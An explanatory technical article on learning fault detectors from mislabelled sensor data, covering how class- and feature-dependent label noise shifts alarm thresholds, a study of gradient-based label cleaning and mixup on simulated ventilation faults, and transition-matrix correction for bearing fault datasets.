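# Learning from mislabelled data in safety-critical monitoring

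## How monitoring data get labelled and what wrong labels do to a detector

Condition monitoring means judging a machine's health from sensor readings while the machine is in use. Vibration sensors on a gearbox, pressure gauges on a hospital steriliser and traffic counters on a computer network all produce long streams of numbers, and a developing fault often leaves some trace in them before anything breaks. A detector is a model that decides from sensor data whether something is wrong. Many detectors learn to do this from past data with labels, which record the class of each piece of data, usually "healthy" or "faulty". Even an anomaly detector, which learns what normal data look like and flags data that differ, depends on someone having declared its training data normal.

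Some of these labels are wrong. Label noise means wrong labels, whether the mistakes are random or systematic, and the noise rate is the share of a class's examples that are mislabelled. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites studies that put the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets at roughly 5%. It adds that most methods for coping with them aim at overall accuracy and ignore cases where one type of error is more serious than another. Monitoring is such a case, since missing a crack in a rotor shaft is more serious than carrying out a needless inspection.

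### How a detector learns from labelled data

Engineers cut a recording from one or more sensors into time windows, perhaps a few seconds each for a fast-turning bearing and half an hour for a ventilation system. Each window gets a label, 1 for faulty or 0 for healthy. The detector is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in a window and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training compares the score with the label, computes a penalty for the mismatch, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. This repeats many times over the whole dataset. Someone then chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes it.

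*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces STAND, a deliberately simple detector built to test how much labels help. It passes the sensor channels through a small network, processes the result forwards and backwards in time with a recurrent network, and gives every time step a score. On five public datasets, including one from a water system in which only 1.05% of the data are anomalous, its average result was 39% higher than the average of more elaborate models that train only on normal data. Labels are therefore useful, at least when they are mostly right.

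The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is −log(s) for a window labelled faulty and −log(1 − s) for a window labelled healthy, where s is the score. Suppose 100 windows look identical to the model and 30 of them are labelled faulty. The average penalty is then −0.3 log(s) − 0.7 log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = 0.3. So the score of a well-fitted detector estimates what share of the windows that look the same to it are labelled faulty. This share is the probability of a fault if the labels are right, but can differ from it if some are wrong.

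### Where the labels come from

Many labels come from rules, such as a program marking a window as faulty when a reading crosses a limit. Others come from the dates in maintenance records. For example, engineers may assume that a system is healthy for a fixed period after a repair, which *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models* (Rombach, Michau and Fink, 2020) gives as a typical cause of mislabelled data. Experts also label data by judgement, and their skill varies. *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data* (Zhao, Birke and colleagues, 2021) mentions data-centre operators of varying expertise who sort service failures into types. In a seeded fault test, engineers deliberately put a known fault into a machine, so the label is certain.

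Most public benchmarks for machine faults come from seeded tests on rigs, but faults staged in a clean laboratory are a poor substitute for real ones in the field. *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (Bassey, Bassey and Fakiyesi, 2026) cites surveys that repeatedly find that such results transfer badly to real deployment. Its own data are nine years of daily readings from an offshore oil field with no fault log, so Bassey and colleagues had to make the labels themselves.

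Bassey and colleagues' procedure shows how much judgement goes into a labelling rule. One rule marks a loss of productivity when the smoothed oil rate falls by more than 30% over 30 days while the valve stays open, but the data don't determine the 30% threshold. The raw file also has zeros in the pressure columns that mean "not recorded". Counting those zeros as missing, the downhole gauges have no reading about a quarter of the time. A low-pressure rule that treated the zeros as real readings would label a dead gauge as a long series of faults, and those labels would look like any others in the finished dataset. To guard against such errors, the researchers kept an event only if the field's development plan described a physical mechanism for it, which left 236 events.

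They then checked the labels with an anomaly detector that had never seen them. It scored days inside the events above other days with an AUROC of 82.5%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty example above a random healthy one, so 50% is chance. The result shows that the rules picked out unusual days, but not that those days contained real faults. The detector and the rules use the same sensors, so a sensor artefact could make a day look unusual to both. Of the 236 events, 167 are shut-ins and the restarts that follow them, so a detector trained on this set would mostly learn to recognise a well stopping and starting.

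### Class-dependent and feature-dependent noise

The harm a wrong label does depends on how it came to be wrong. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) sets out the three standard types of label noise. In the simplest, every example has the same chance of being mislabelled. Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends only on the true class. Under feature-dependent noise, it also depends on the data, so some kinds of window are mislabelled more often than others.

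If a clerk copying repair tickets into the database that supplies the labels skips one ticket in five, regardless of what is on it, a fifth of the faults are labelled healthy, whatever their size. This is class-dependent noise. If a bearing crack grows for six weeks before a mechanic notices it and logs the date, the last, loud days before the repair are labelled correctly, but the faint early weeks are labelled healthy. This noise is feature-dependent, because the windows with the weakest traces of the fault are the ones mislabelled. *Label self-correction intelligent diagnosis method and embedded system for axle box bearings* lists such delayed labelling, along with annotation errors, among the causes of wrong labels in data from high-speed trains.

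Label noise in real datasets seems to be mostly feature-dependent, according to recent studies reported in *Directional Label Diffusion Model for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2025). Experiments often flip labels at random instead, because that takes only one line of code.

### Why small error rates are serious when faults are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 time windows are truly faulty. Suppose also that 1% of the healthy windows are labelled "faulty", perhaps because a rule fires on sensor artefacts, and 20% of the faulty ones are labelled "healthy". Then 99 of the 9,900 healthy windows get the wrong label, and 80 of the 100 faulty windows keep the right one. The training data therefore contain 179 windows labelled "faulty", of which 99, or 55%, are healthy.

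Because faults are rare, overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of label quality here, and it is a bad measure of the detector for the same reason. This dataset has 119 wrong labels out of 10,000, so it is 98.8% accurate. A labeller who wrote "healthy" on every window without looking would make only 100 mistakes and score 99%, but the resulting dataset would have no windows labelled as faults.

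The trouble comes from the proportions. There are 99 healthy windows for every faulty one, so a tiny leak from the large class is enough to swamp the small class. With the same two error rates and a different share of faults, the picture changes completely:

| Truly faulty windows, per 10,000 | Healthy windows labelled faulty | Faulty windows labelled faulty | Share of "faulty" labels that are wrong |
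|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 4,000 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 800 | 10% |
| 100 | 99 | 80 | 55% |
| 10 | 100 | 8 | 93% |

The top row roughly matches a balanced laboratory benchmark, and the lower rows are closer to a fleet in service. When one window in a hundred is faulty, the labelling rule could mislabel only about four of the 9,900 healthy windows and still keep the share of its "faulty" labels that are wrong below 5%. Few rules are likely to be that accurate on real sensor data.

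Rare faults are hard to learn even with perfect labels, because a model can keep its average penalty low by fitting mainly the healthy class. *Label-smoothing dynamic decoupling augmented network for intelligent fault diagnosis* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare faults and wrong labels together in machinery, where a model has few examples of uncommon faults and some of those are mislabelled. A large neural network can make this worse by memorising individual wrong labels, which makes it perform worse on new data.

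### What the noise does to the alarm threshold

Memorisation and scarcity are problems of having too little data. Label noise also has an effect that would remain with unlimited data and a perfect fit. For class-dependent noise, a few lines of algebra give this effect exactly.

Let a be the chance that a healthy example gets the label "faulty", b the chance that a faulty one gets the label "healthy", and p the true probability of a fault in a given window. The window can end up with the label "faulty" in two ways. Either it is faulty and keeps its label, with probability p(1 − b), or it is healthy and gets the wrong one, with probability (1 − p)a. The sum is the share of faulty labels among windows of this kind, which is what a perfectly fitted detector puts out:

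score = (1 − a − b)p + a

The score would run from 0 to 1 if the labels were clean, but with noisy labels it runs from a, for a window that is certainly healthy, to 1 − b, for a window that is certainly faulty. In the example of the 10,000 windows, it runs from 1% to 80%.

An alarm threshold of 50% on this compressed scale no longer corresponds to a 50% chance of a fault. Setting the score to 0.5 and solving for p gives the threshold that the detector really applies:

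true threshold = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proves essentially this result as a lemma. For a = 0.01 and b = 0.2, the threshold is 0.49/0.79, or 62%. A window with a 55% chance of a fault should set off an alarm under the original rule, but it scores 44% and the system stays quiet. The system misses windows with a 50% to 62% chance of a fault, where the evidence favours a fault, but not overwhelmingly.

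If b rises to 0.6, so that the records miss three faults in five, the detector's score cannot exceed 40%. With a 50% threshold, it never alarms, even for a window that is certainly faulty. Training would not reveal this, because the detector fits its labels as well as possible. The formula shows that the same failure occurs whenever b exceeds 0.5, however small a is.

The threshold moves only when the two rates differ, because if a equals b the formula gives 50% whatever their size (with a = b = 0.2 it is 0.3/0.6). This probably explains some of the good results in experiments with evenly spread noise. Zhao and colleagues trained three types of classifier on 14,000 records of attacks on an internet-connected thermostat, replaced a growing share of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, and tested on 6,000 clean records. A small neural network was about as accurate with 40% of the labels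 altered as with none, while the two simpler classifiers lost accuracy faster. At 40%, the right class is still the most common label for each kind of record, so the best decision does not change. The two rates are rarely equal in monitoring records, and b is usually larger than a because people are much more likely to miss a fault than to report a healthy machine as broken.

Operators of safety-critical equipment often want an alarm at a risk well below 50%, because a missed fault is much worse than an unnecessary inspection. At such low thresholds, label noise can cause extra alarms instead of missed faults. The score overstates the risk when the true risk is below a/(a + b), just under 5% in the example, and understates it above that. A threshold t on the score acts as a threshold of (t − a)/(1 − a − b) on the true risk. With a = 0.01, no window scores below 1%, so an operator who asked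 for an alarm at a 1% risk of a fault would get one for every window.

### Why moving the threshold repairs the detector

The score is a linear function of p with slope 1 − a − b. As long as a + b is below 1, a window with a higher true probability of a fault always gets a higher score, so the noise narrows the range of scores without changing their order. If a + b equalled 1, every window would get the same score and the labels would carry no information about faults. If a + b exceeded 1, the ranking would be reversed.

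Because the order survives, the repair is to move the threshold along with the scale. For an alarm at a true probability of 50%, the correct setting on the noisy score is (1 − b + a)/2, which Natarajan and colleagues also derive:

| a | b | Range of scores | What a 50% threshold really means | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1–80% | 62% | 40.5% |
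| 0.01 | 0.4 | 1–60% | 83% | 30.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 1–40% | no alarm at all | 20.5% |

Even the silent detector in the last row works again once the threshold is lowered to 20.5%. The same correction can instead be made during training by giving mistakes on windows labelled faulty more weight than mistakes on windows labelled healthy, about 1.5 times as much in the second row and almost 4 times as much in the last. Intuitively, a "healthy" label deserves less trust when many faults go unrecorded. On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

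*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) generalises the ranking result by proving that AUROC on noisy labels increases linearly with AUROC on true labels. In the example, a detector that ranked every faulty window above every healthy one would have an AUROC of only about 72% on its own noisy training labels, but no other ranking would do better. A developer who tunes for the highest AUROC on the noisy data is therefore also tuning for the highest AUROC on the true labels, without needing to know a or b.

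Choosing the threshold is harder, because the corrected values in the table depend on both noise rates, a and b. Menon and colleagues (2015) identify one exception, the balanced error, which is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. Setting the threshold at the share of windows labelled "faulty", here 1.79%, minimises the balanced error without any knowledge of the noise rates. This threshold selects exactly the windows whose true probability of a fault is above the true average of 1%. The paper gives strong evidence that the balanced error is essentially the only criterion with this property, so an operator who considers a missed fault five or fifty times worse than a false alarm still has to find out a and b.

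The noise rates can sometimes be estimated from the detector's scores. If the data include some windows that are unmistakably healthy and some that are unmistakably faulty, the lowest score is a, the fraction of healthy windows labelled faulty, and the highest is 1 − b, where b is the fraction of faulty windows labelled healthy. With 80 correctly labelled faults among 10,000 windows, the estimate of b depends on a handful of examples, and a network that has memorised its labels will push scores towards 0 and 1 whatever the noise rates are. A held-out set doesn't help much if it comes from the same records. Rombach and colleagues point out that validation data usually share the label bias of the training data, so a detector can perform well on both and still misjudge the machine's condition.

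The rates may also differ between organisations. In federated learning, several parties, which could be airlines or hospitals, train one model together without pooling their records, and each may label them in its own way. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for this setting in *Federated learning with noisy labels*.

### Why no single threshold repairs feature-dependent noise

All of this assumed that a and b are the same for every window. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) showed that when a and b vary with the data, the equation still holds for each window separately. But windows of different kinds then sit on different straight lines, so their order can change.

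Wrong labels can make a detector rank a less likely fault above a more likely one. For example, windows from the early stage of a bearing crack might have a true fault probability of 70%. Mechanics log such cracks late, so 80% of the faulty windows are labelled "healthy" (b = 0.8), while 1% of the healthy ones are labelled "faulty" (a = 0.01). A detector that learns these labels gives the windows a score of (1 − a − b) × 0.7 + a, which is 0.19 × 0.7 + 0.01, or about 14%. Windows from the same machine's start-up, when everything rattles, might have a true fault probability of 10%. If the labelling rule marks 20% of the healthy ones as faulty and misses 10% of the faulty ones, their score is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 27%. A threshold of 20% then raises an alarm at every start-up and misses the crack, and any threshold low enough to catch the crack also raises an alarm at the start-ups. Someone who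 knew a and b for each kind of window could correct the scores, but they would need to know which windows the records get wrong, and how often.

Some forms of feature-dependent noise do less damage, and the 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues analyses two of them. In one, an unclear trace confuses annotators equally in both directions, so a healthy and a faulty window with the same data have the same chance f of a wrong label, and f stays below one half. The score is then above 50% exactly when the true probability is, so a 50% threshold remains correct. This guarantee covers only the 50% threshold. An operator who wants an alarm when the true probability reaches 5% would need to set the threshold at 5% where f is zero and at 32% where f is 0.3.

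In the other case, wrong labels leave the ranking of windows intact. The chance of a wrong label depends only on how suspicious a window looks and is highest where the evidence is evenly balanced. In addition, b − a must not grow as windows look more suspicious. The paper tested a detector built for this kind of noise on pairs of handwritten digits, giving hard-to-tell images more wrong labels than easy ones. On one pair, with 16% of the labels flipped, both the detector and ordinary regression stayed near 99% accuracy on clean test images. With 39% flipped, the detector reached 88% and regression 83%. These results are encouraging, but the digits came in similar numbers, whereas faults are rarer than normal windows.

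Late logging fits neither case well. It labels faulty windows as healthy but not the reverse, and the errors depend on more than how suspicious a window looks. A machine that mechanics inspect every week will have its cracks logged sooner than one they inspect every year, even when the vibration traces are the same. If the sensor data also reveal which machine is which, such as through its load or speed, the detector will learn to give the same crack a lower score on the machine inspected less often.

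Any correction has limits here. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states that learning under feature-dependent noise requires a + b to be below 1 for every example, not just on average. For faults so faint that nobody ever records them, b is close to 1, and the labels for those windows carry almost no information about the machine. Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, correct the training penalty by estimating one flip probability for each example. One number is enough because their model assumes, as in the case of the confused annotators, that healthy and faulty examples with the same data are equally likely to be mislabelled. A late log breaks that assumption, because the early windows of a real crack are labelled healthy by mistake while equally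 quiet windows from a sound bearing are labelled correctly. Measuring how often this happens requires verified labels, meaning labels confirmed by independent physical evidence such as a teardown or a shop inspection.

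## Building ventilation faults with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels exactly by starting with data whose labels are certain and changing some of them on purpose. Rombach and colleagues at ETH Zurich did this in 2020, in an early controlled study of label noise in fault detection. They mislabelled up to 40% of their training data, left the test labels unchanged, and compared several ways of training a neural network on the partly mislabelled data.

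### Twenty-six simulated days

The data describe an air-handling unit, the machine that heats or cools air and blows it through a building's ducts. They include three types of fault: a leaking valve on the heating coil, a stuck valve on the cooling coil, and a stuck damper on the outdoor air intake. Rombach and colleagues cut 26 days of one-minute readings into 1,247 half-hour windows, 623 healthy and 624 faulty. Each window holds 30 readings from each of 15 sensors, or 450 numbers. A random fifth of the windows formed the test set, leaving about 1,000 for training.

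The unit is a computer simulation. Granderson, Lin and colleagues (2020) published the dataset in *Building fault detection data to aid diagnostic algorithm creation and performance testing* and imposed the faults themselves, for example by holding the cooling valve 15% open whatever the controller commanded. The labels are therefore as certain as in a seeded fault test. Labels from real buildings are rarely this certain, because faults often go unnoticed, and fault detection software, where it is running, doesn't record whether anyone confirmed its alarms. *A dataset for fault detection and diagnosis of an air handling unit* (Ahern, O'Sullivan and Bruton, 2023) contains readings from a unit in a working factory, with no record of which periods were faulty.

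Rombach and colleagues created label noise by flipping the labels of randomly chosen training windows, at rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results. For comparison, they did the same with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, treating 0 to 3 as one class and 4 to 9 as the other.

### Memorisation

Ordinary training reached 94% accuracy on the test windows when all the training labels were right. With 10, 20, 30 and 40% of them wrong, accuracy fell to 90, 83, 79 and 63%.

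The network loses accuracy because it memorises individual wrong labels. A shifted alarm threshold cannot explain the loss, because labels were flipped at the same rate in both classes. The network has about 158,000 adjustable weights and only 1,000 training windows, so it can easily fit each wrong label separately. At 40% noise it is right 63% of the time, hardly better than the 60% or so expected from a detector that copies the recorded label of the most similar training window.

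The idea comes from two papers presented in 2017. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Ordinary training with the same settings still fitted the random labels perfectly, but accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) then examined whether networks learn real data the same way they learn random data. They trained a network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from 100 different starting points. Some real images were classified correctly almost every time and others almost never, while random data showed much less of this difference. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and fit the exceptions later.

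Early in training, the network should go through a period when it has learnt what a stuck valve looks like but has not yet learnt that one particular stuck-valve window is labelled healthy. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives two such stages mathematically, though only for a small two-layer network and random label flips. The early stage is hard to exploit without clean data to show when it ends.

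### Finding suspect windows by their gradients

Rombach and colleagues tried to catch the wrong labels before the network fitted them. Their signal is the gradient of each window, which is the change to the weights that training on this window alone would produce. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of every training window, and average it within each layer of the network, so that each window has one number per layer.
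2. Take all windows with the same label and find the 25th and 75th percentiles of these numbers in each layer. The distance between the two is the interquartile range.
3. Draw a lower limit 1.5 interquartile ranges below the 25th percentile and an upper limit 1.5 above the 75th. If the percentiles are −0.002 and 0.002, for example, the range is 0.004 and the limits are −0.008 and 0.008.
4. Mark a window as suspect if its number falls outside the limits in any layer. A window at 0.011 would be suspect.

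The procedure repeats throughout training, so a window can join or leave the list. A rough guess of the noise rate sets a cap on how many windows the method may treat as suspect.

A wrong label should stand out at first because it produces a large gradient under the cross-entropy penalty. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gradient contains the factor 1 − q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. If the network has learnt the general pattern and gives a wrong label a probability of 5%, the factor is 0.95. Once it has memorised the label and gives it 99%, the factor is 0.01 and the window no longer stands out. Detection by gradient size therefore has to start early, before the network memorises the wrong labels.

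At first, the method flagged 95% of the wrong labels in the ventilation data at 10% noise and 87% at 20%. It also flagged 144 correctly labelled windows at 10% noise and 141 at 20%, or 16% and 18% of all correctly labelled windows. Only about 100 labels were wrong at 10% noise, so the first list held more correctly labelled windows (144) than mislabelled ones (roughly 95). By the last epoch, the method flagged only 8% and 9% of the correctly labelled windows. Even with no wrong labels, it flagged about 141 windows in each of the first 273 epochs.

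Under heavy noise, the method had the opposite problem and missed many wrong labels. On the digits with 40% of labels flipped, it at first found only 13% of the wrong labels. It later found up to 67%, but also flagged 20% of the correct ones. It probably missed wrong labels because its limits are calculated from the same mislabelled data. When more than a quarter of the windows in a class are mislabelled, the wrong labels can shift the percentiles that set the limits, widening the limits until few windows fall outside them.

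### Mixup

The second ingredient is a training technique that makes memorisation harder without identifying any wrong labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed to train a network on blends of two randomly chosen examples instead of the examples themselves. The blend takes a share λ of the first and 1 − λ of the second, and applies the same shares to their labels:

blended data = λ × data₁ + (1 − λ) × data₂

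blended label = λ × label₁ + (1 − λ) × label₂

Suppose a healthy window of readings (label 0) has supply air at 13 °C, and one recorded with a stuck cooling valve (label 1) has supply air at 23 °C. With λ = 0.7, the blended temperature is 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 23 = 16 °C, and the other readings blend in the same way. The blended label is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which the network should output for the blended window.

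If the record wrongly lists the second window as healthy, the blended label is 0 instead of 0.3, an error of 0.3. Without blending, the error would be 1. In the next epoch the window is blended with a different partner, using a different λ, so the network doesn't train on the same wrong example twice and has little to memorise. Instead, it learns the patterns that many windows share.

A setting called α controls how strongly the examples mix. At α = 0.4 most blends are close to one of the two originals, and at α = 32 nearly all lie between 38:62 and 62:38. Zhang and colleagues tested large values on a collection of small photographs with half of the training labels replaced at random. With ordinary training, the test error fell as low as 18.8% but ended at 44.6%, by which time the network had fitted over 99% of the random labels. With mixup at α = 32, the final test error was 12.7%. On a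 large image collection with ordinary labels, however, they found that a high α keeps the network from learning enough.

### The remedies compared

Rombach and colleagues combined the two ideas by blending suspect windows strongly (α = 32) and the others weakly (α = 0.4), always with a partner that was not suspect. This mixes a wrong label about equally with one that is probably right. When they gave the network the true list of wrong labels, the scheme reached 93% or 94% at every noise level from 10% to 40%, so the remaining losses come mostly from errors in detecting wrong labels.

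Without the true list, they compared four ways of using the suspects. One leaves the current suspects out of the next update, and another blends them strongly. A stricter version blends strongly every window that has ever been suspect. The last adds relabelling, which permanently replaces labels with a mixture of the old label and the network's current prediction. Test accuracy on the ventilation data was:

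| Training method | 0% wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94% | 90% | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Mixup | 94% | 92% | 89% | 83% | 73% |
| Leave out current suspects | 92% | 87% | 84% | 85% | 77% |
| Blend current suspects strongly | 95% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 72% |
| Blend all past suspects strongly | 94% | 85% | 87% | 84% | 79% |
| The same, with relabelling | 94% | 86% | 86% | 84% | 83% |

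At 40% noise, relabelling is clearly the best method, with 83% against 73% for mixup. At 10% noise it reaches only 86%, below both mixup (92%) and ordinary training (90%). The false alarms in the detection step explain this fairly well. They affect 144 good windows, too many to lose from a dataset of 1,000, and the method continues to treat a window as suspect once it has been flagged. On the 60,000 digits, where good examples are plentiful, relabelling matched mixup at 10% noise (97% each) and did much better at 40% (93% against 79%).

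The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. The test set has about 250 windows, so each window accounts for 0.4 percentage points. Plain mixup at 40% noise scored 73% here but 78% in the trial run with the true list, apparently with the same settings. The gap between relabelling and mixup holds at both ends of the table despite this variation, but the ranking at 20% and 30% could easily change in a repeat.

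### When the assumed noise level is wrong

All these methods need an estimate of the noise rate. Rombach and colleagues used three levels: little (under 10%), medium (10 to 30%) and massive (30 to 50%). The estimate sets α for mixup and the cap on the number of suspect samples. They argue that engineers can usually supply an estimate this rough. They also tested what happens when it is wrong.

Overestimating the label noise makes relabelling less accurate. When all the labels were correct but the method assumed massive noise, accuracy on the ventilation data was 86%, compared with 94% under the right assumption, so the error rate more than doubled. Plain mixup stayed at 94% under the same wrong assumption. The wrong assumption again did less harm on the digits, where relabelling reached 97%.

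Every method did worse when the share of wrong labels was underestimated. With 40% of the labels wrong and an assumption of little noise, both mixup and strong blending of suspects fell to 69%. With 20% wrong, mixup still reached 90%, while the blending method dropped to 86% because the number of suspects exceeded its cap, and it then takes hardly any of them into account. Plain mixup did best on average over all the wrong guesses. It is probably the safer choice for an engineer who doesn't know how many labels are wrong, even though it loses ten points in the worst case.

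Rombach and colleagues suggest that a wrong guess about the noise level is easy to notice, because the number of suspects will keep exceeding the cap. But this check can only reveal an underestimate, and overestimates do the most harm to relabelling. It can also give a false alarm, since 141 suspects among 1,000 clean windows exceed the 10% cap for little noise.

A better approach may be to measure the noise rate early in training. Li, Fan and colleagues compared each training label with the network's own prediction after two epochs. On photographs with human labels, of which 39.4% were wrong, the prediction and label disagreed in 39.5% of cases. After 40 epochs they disagreed in only 0.6%, because the network had memorised nearly all the labels. However, on a clean collection with 100 classes, the early disagreement rate was 8.8%, because hard examples look like wrong labels early in training.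 These networks were also pretrained on a large general image collection, and early disagreement may estimate the noise rate less accurately for a ventilation detector trained from scratch.

Their main method estimates the noise rate after memorisation. It checks which weights a gradient would change and whether that pattern fits a different label better, ignoring the gradient's size. On the same photographs, it ranked a wrong label above a right one 96.5% of the time, against 74.8% for gradient size. The average was 72% on text tasks with only a few classes, so the method may also do worse on fault detection, which has two. Its estimate of the noise rate is a lower bound, and was 54 to 96% of the true rate for one network on one image collection.

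Other research on detecting wrong labels tends to assume that the noise rate is known. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) let every method flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, a number no operator would know. No method was best in every test. The most dependable one averaged the network's predictions over the whole training run, which makes it less sensitive to when the network starts memorising labels.

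### Random flips and real mistakes

The largest weakness of the ventilation study is that its label errors were random. A technician who finds a leaking valve a week late leaves a run of similar windows with the same wrong label. Their gradients would resemble each other, and few would look like outliers. The classes were also balanced, which they almost never are in service. Because the split was random, most test windows sit next to training windows from the same simulated day, so the test is weak evidence of how well faults would be detected in another building or season.

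Research on images suggests that realistic errors are harder to deal with. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labelling mistakes with artificial ones at the same noise rate and found that networks memorise the human ones more easily, because people tend to mislabel images that are misleading. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on tissue images in nine classes, with half of the training labels wrong. When the errors were random, ordinary training reached 93.8% at its best epoch. When they were feature-dependent, meaning that each image had its own chance of being mislabelled and the wrong class was usually plausible, it reached only 76.6%. Even ideal early stopping cannot recover those 17 points, so the harm begins well before the late stage of training that the 2017 papers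 warned about.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced errors more like those from a failing sensor. They degraded photographs with blur, pixel noise and similar damage, then used four networks to label the damaged versions. With nearly half the labels wrong, a well-known form of sample selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest penalty, reached 45% accuracy, compared with 66% when the errors came from careless labellers. Ordinary training fell only from 63% to 61%. A wrong label that matches a damaged input is as easy to fit as a right one, so a method that looks for hard-to-fit examples keeps the mislabelled ones. The gradient method would probably have the same difficulty. Li, Fan and colleagues found a milder form of this problem, recovering 54% of human errors between unrelated classes but only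 28% of those between similar ones. In monitoring, faint faults recorded as healthy are errors between similar classes.

Tuning a method and deciding when to stop training now seem possible without clean data, although Rombach and colleagues assumed otherwise. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with random errors, the epoch that scored best on held-out data with equally noisy labels reached 93.0% on the clean test, compared with a best possible 93.8% and 52.3% at the end of training. *crowd-hpo* (2025) also reports that choosing settings on noisy labels is much better than keeping the defaults.

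The size of the held-out set also matters, and Ma and colleagues had 10,004 held-out images. With 40% of labels randomly flipped, a detector with a true accuracy of 94% scores only about 59% on the noisy labels, and one with a true accuracy of 63% scores about 53%. A hundred held-out ventilation windows could not reliably tell the two apart, because chance alone moves such a score by about five points. A larger set would reduce that variation but would still share any bias in the records.

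Some stopping rules need no held-out data. One counts how many training examples change predicted class from one epoch to the next, and stops training when that count reaches its first minimum. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compared 16 rules of this kind and used clean labels to decide which was best.

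## Bearing faults and the training methods built for wrong labels

The ventilation study put wrong labels into simulated data. Researchers who design training methods for mislabelled machine data usually work with bearings, which hold balls or rollers between two rings so that a shaft can turn with little friction. A pit in one of the rings jolts every ball that rolls over it, which leaves a regular knock in the vibration signal. Researchers can also damage bearings on purpose and run them on a test rig, so they know every true label before they corrupt some of them.

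*Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes two widely used bearing datasets. The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) dataset covers healthy bearings and bearings with a single defect in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. The Paderborn dataset covers 32 bearings, of which 6 are healthy, 12 have artificial damage and 14 wore out in accelerated lifetime tests. The CWRU defects are drilled or engraved and, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019), are much easier to detect than the flaking and roughness of an ageing bearing.

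Many of the methods are meant for trains. The bearing inside a train's axle box, the housing at the end of the axle, carries the weight of the vehicle. Fault datasets for these bearings often contain mislabelled samples, which *Semi-supervised multi-indicator noise filtered optimization for fault diagnosis* (2026) attributes to lengthy data collection and difficult manual annotation. A training method can correct the loss for known labelling errors, limit how much a single label can add to the loss, or estimate which labels are reliable.

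### Correcting the penalty with a transition matrix

A transition matrix describes labelling errors, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. Each entry is the probability that a window from the row's class is given the column's label, so every row adds up to 1. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) defines noise as symmetric when all off-diagonal entries are equal. With three classes and a noise rate η, the first row is 1 − η, η/2, η/2. If the off-diagonal entries differ, the noise is asymmetric.

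With two classes, the matrix holds the rates a and b from the threshold formulas. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.3:

| True condition | Recorded as healthy | Recorded as faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Faulty | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The forward correction multiplies the network's output by this matrix before comparing it with the label. Suppose the network gives a window a 20% chance of being healthy and an 80% chance of being faulty. The chance that the window is recorded as "healthy" is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the chance that it is recorded as "faulty" is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58. If the recorded label is "healthy", the ordinary cross-entropy loss is −log(0.2), or 1.61, and the corrected loss is −log(0.42), or 0.87. The corrected loss for this label can never exceed −log(0.3), or 1.20, even if the network gives a fault a probability of 1, because the matrix includes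 a 30% chance that the mechanics missed the fault.

The correction also changes what the network ends up learning. If 100 windows look identical and 80 of them are truly faulty, about 58 will have the label "faulty". Ordinary training settles on a score of 58% for these windows, while corrected training settles on 80% because the matrix turns that output into 58%. Once engineers remove the matrix, a threshold of 50% again means a 50% chance of a fault. With two classes, moving the threshold after training achieves the same thing, but the correction extends to any number of classes, so it can also handle confusion between, for example, inner-ring and ball defects.

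The correction is accurate only if the matrix is. If mechanics miss half of the faults but the matrix assumes they miss 30%, the network will give a 53% probability to windows that have an 80% chance of a fault. The matrix is usually estimated by extending the method for a and b to more classes. An ordinary network is trained on the noisy labels, and its outputs for the windows it assigns most confidently to each class are used as that class's row. Every class therefore needs some windows that clearly belong to it.

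As with a and b, the estimate fails once the network has memorised its labels. The networks of Li, Fan and colleagues, for example, reproduced nearly all the wrong labels after 40 epochs. A matrix estimated from such a network would have values near 1 along its diagonal and correct almost nothing, so the matrix has to be estimated at an early epoch.
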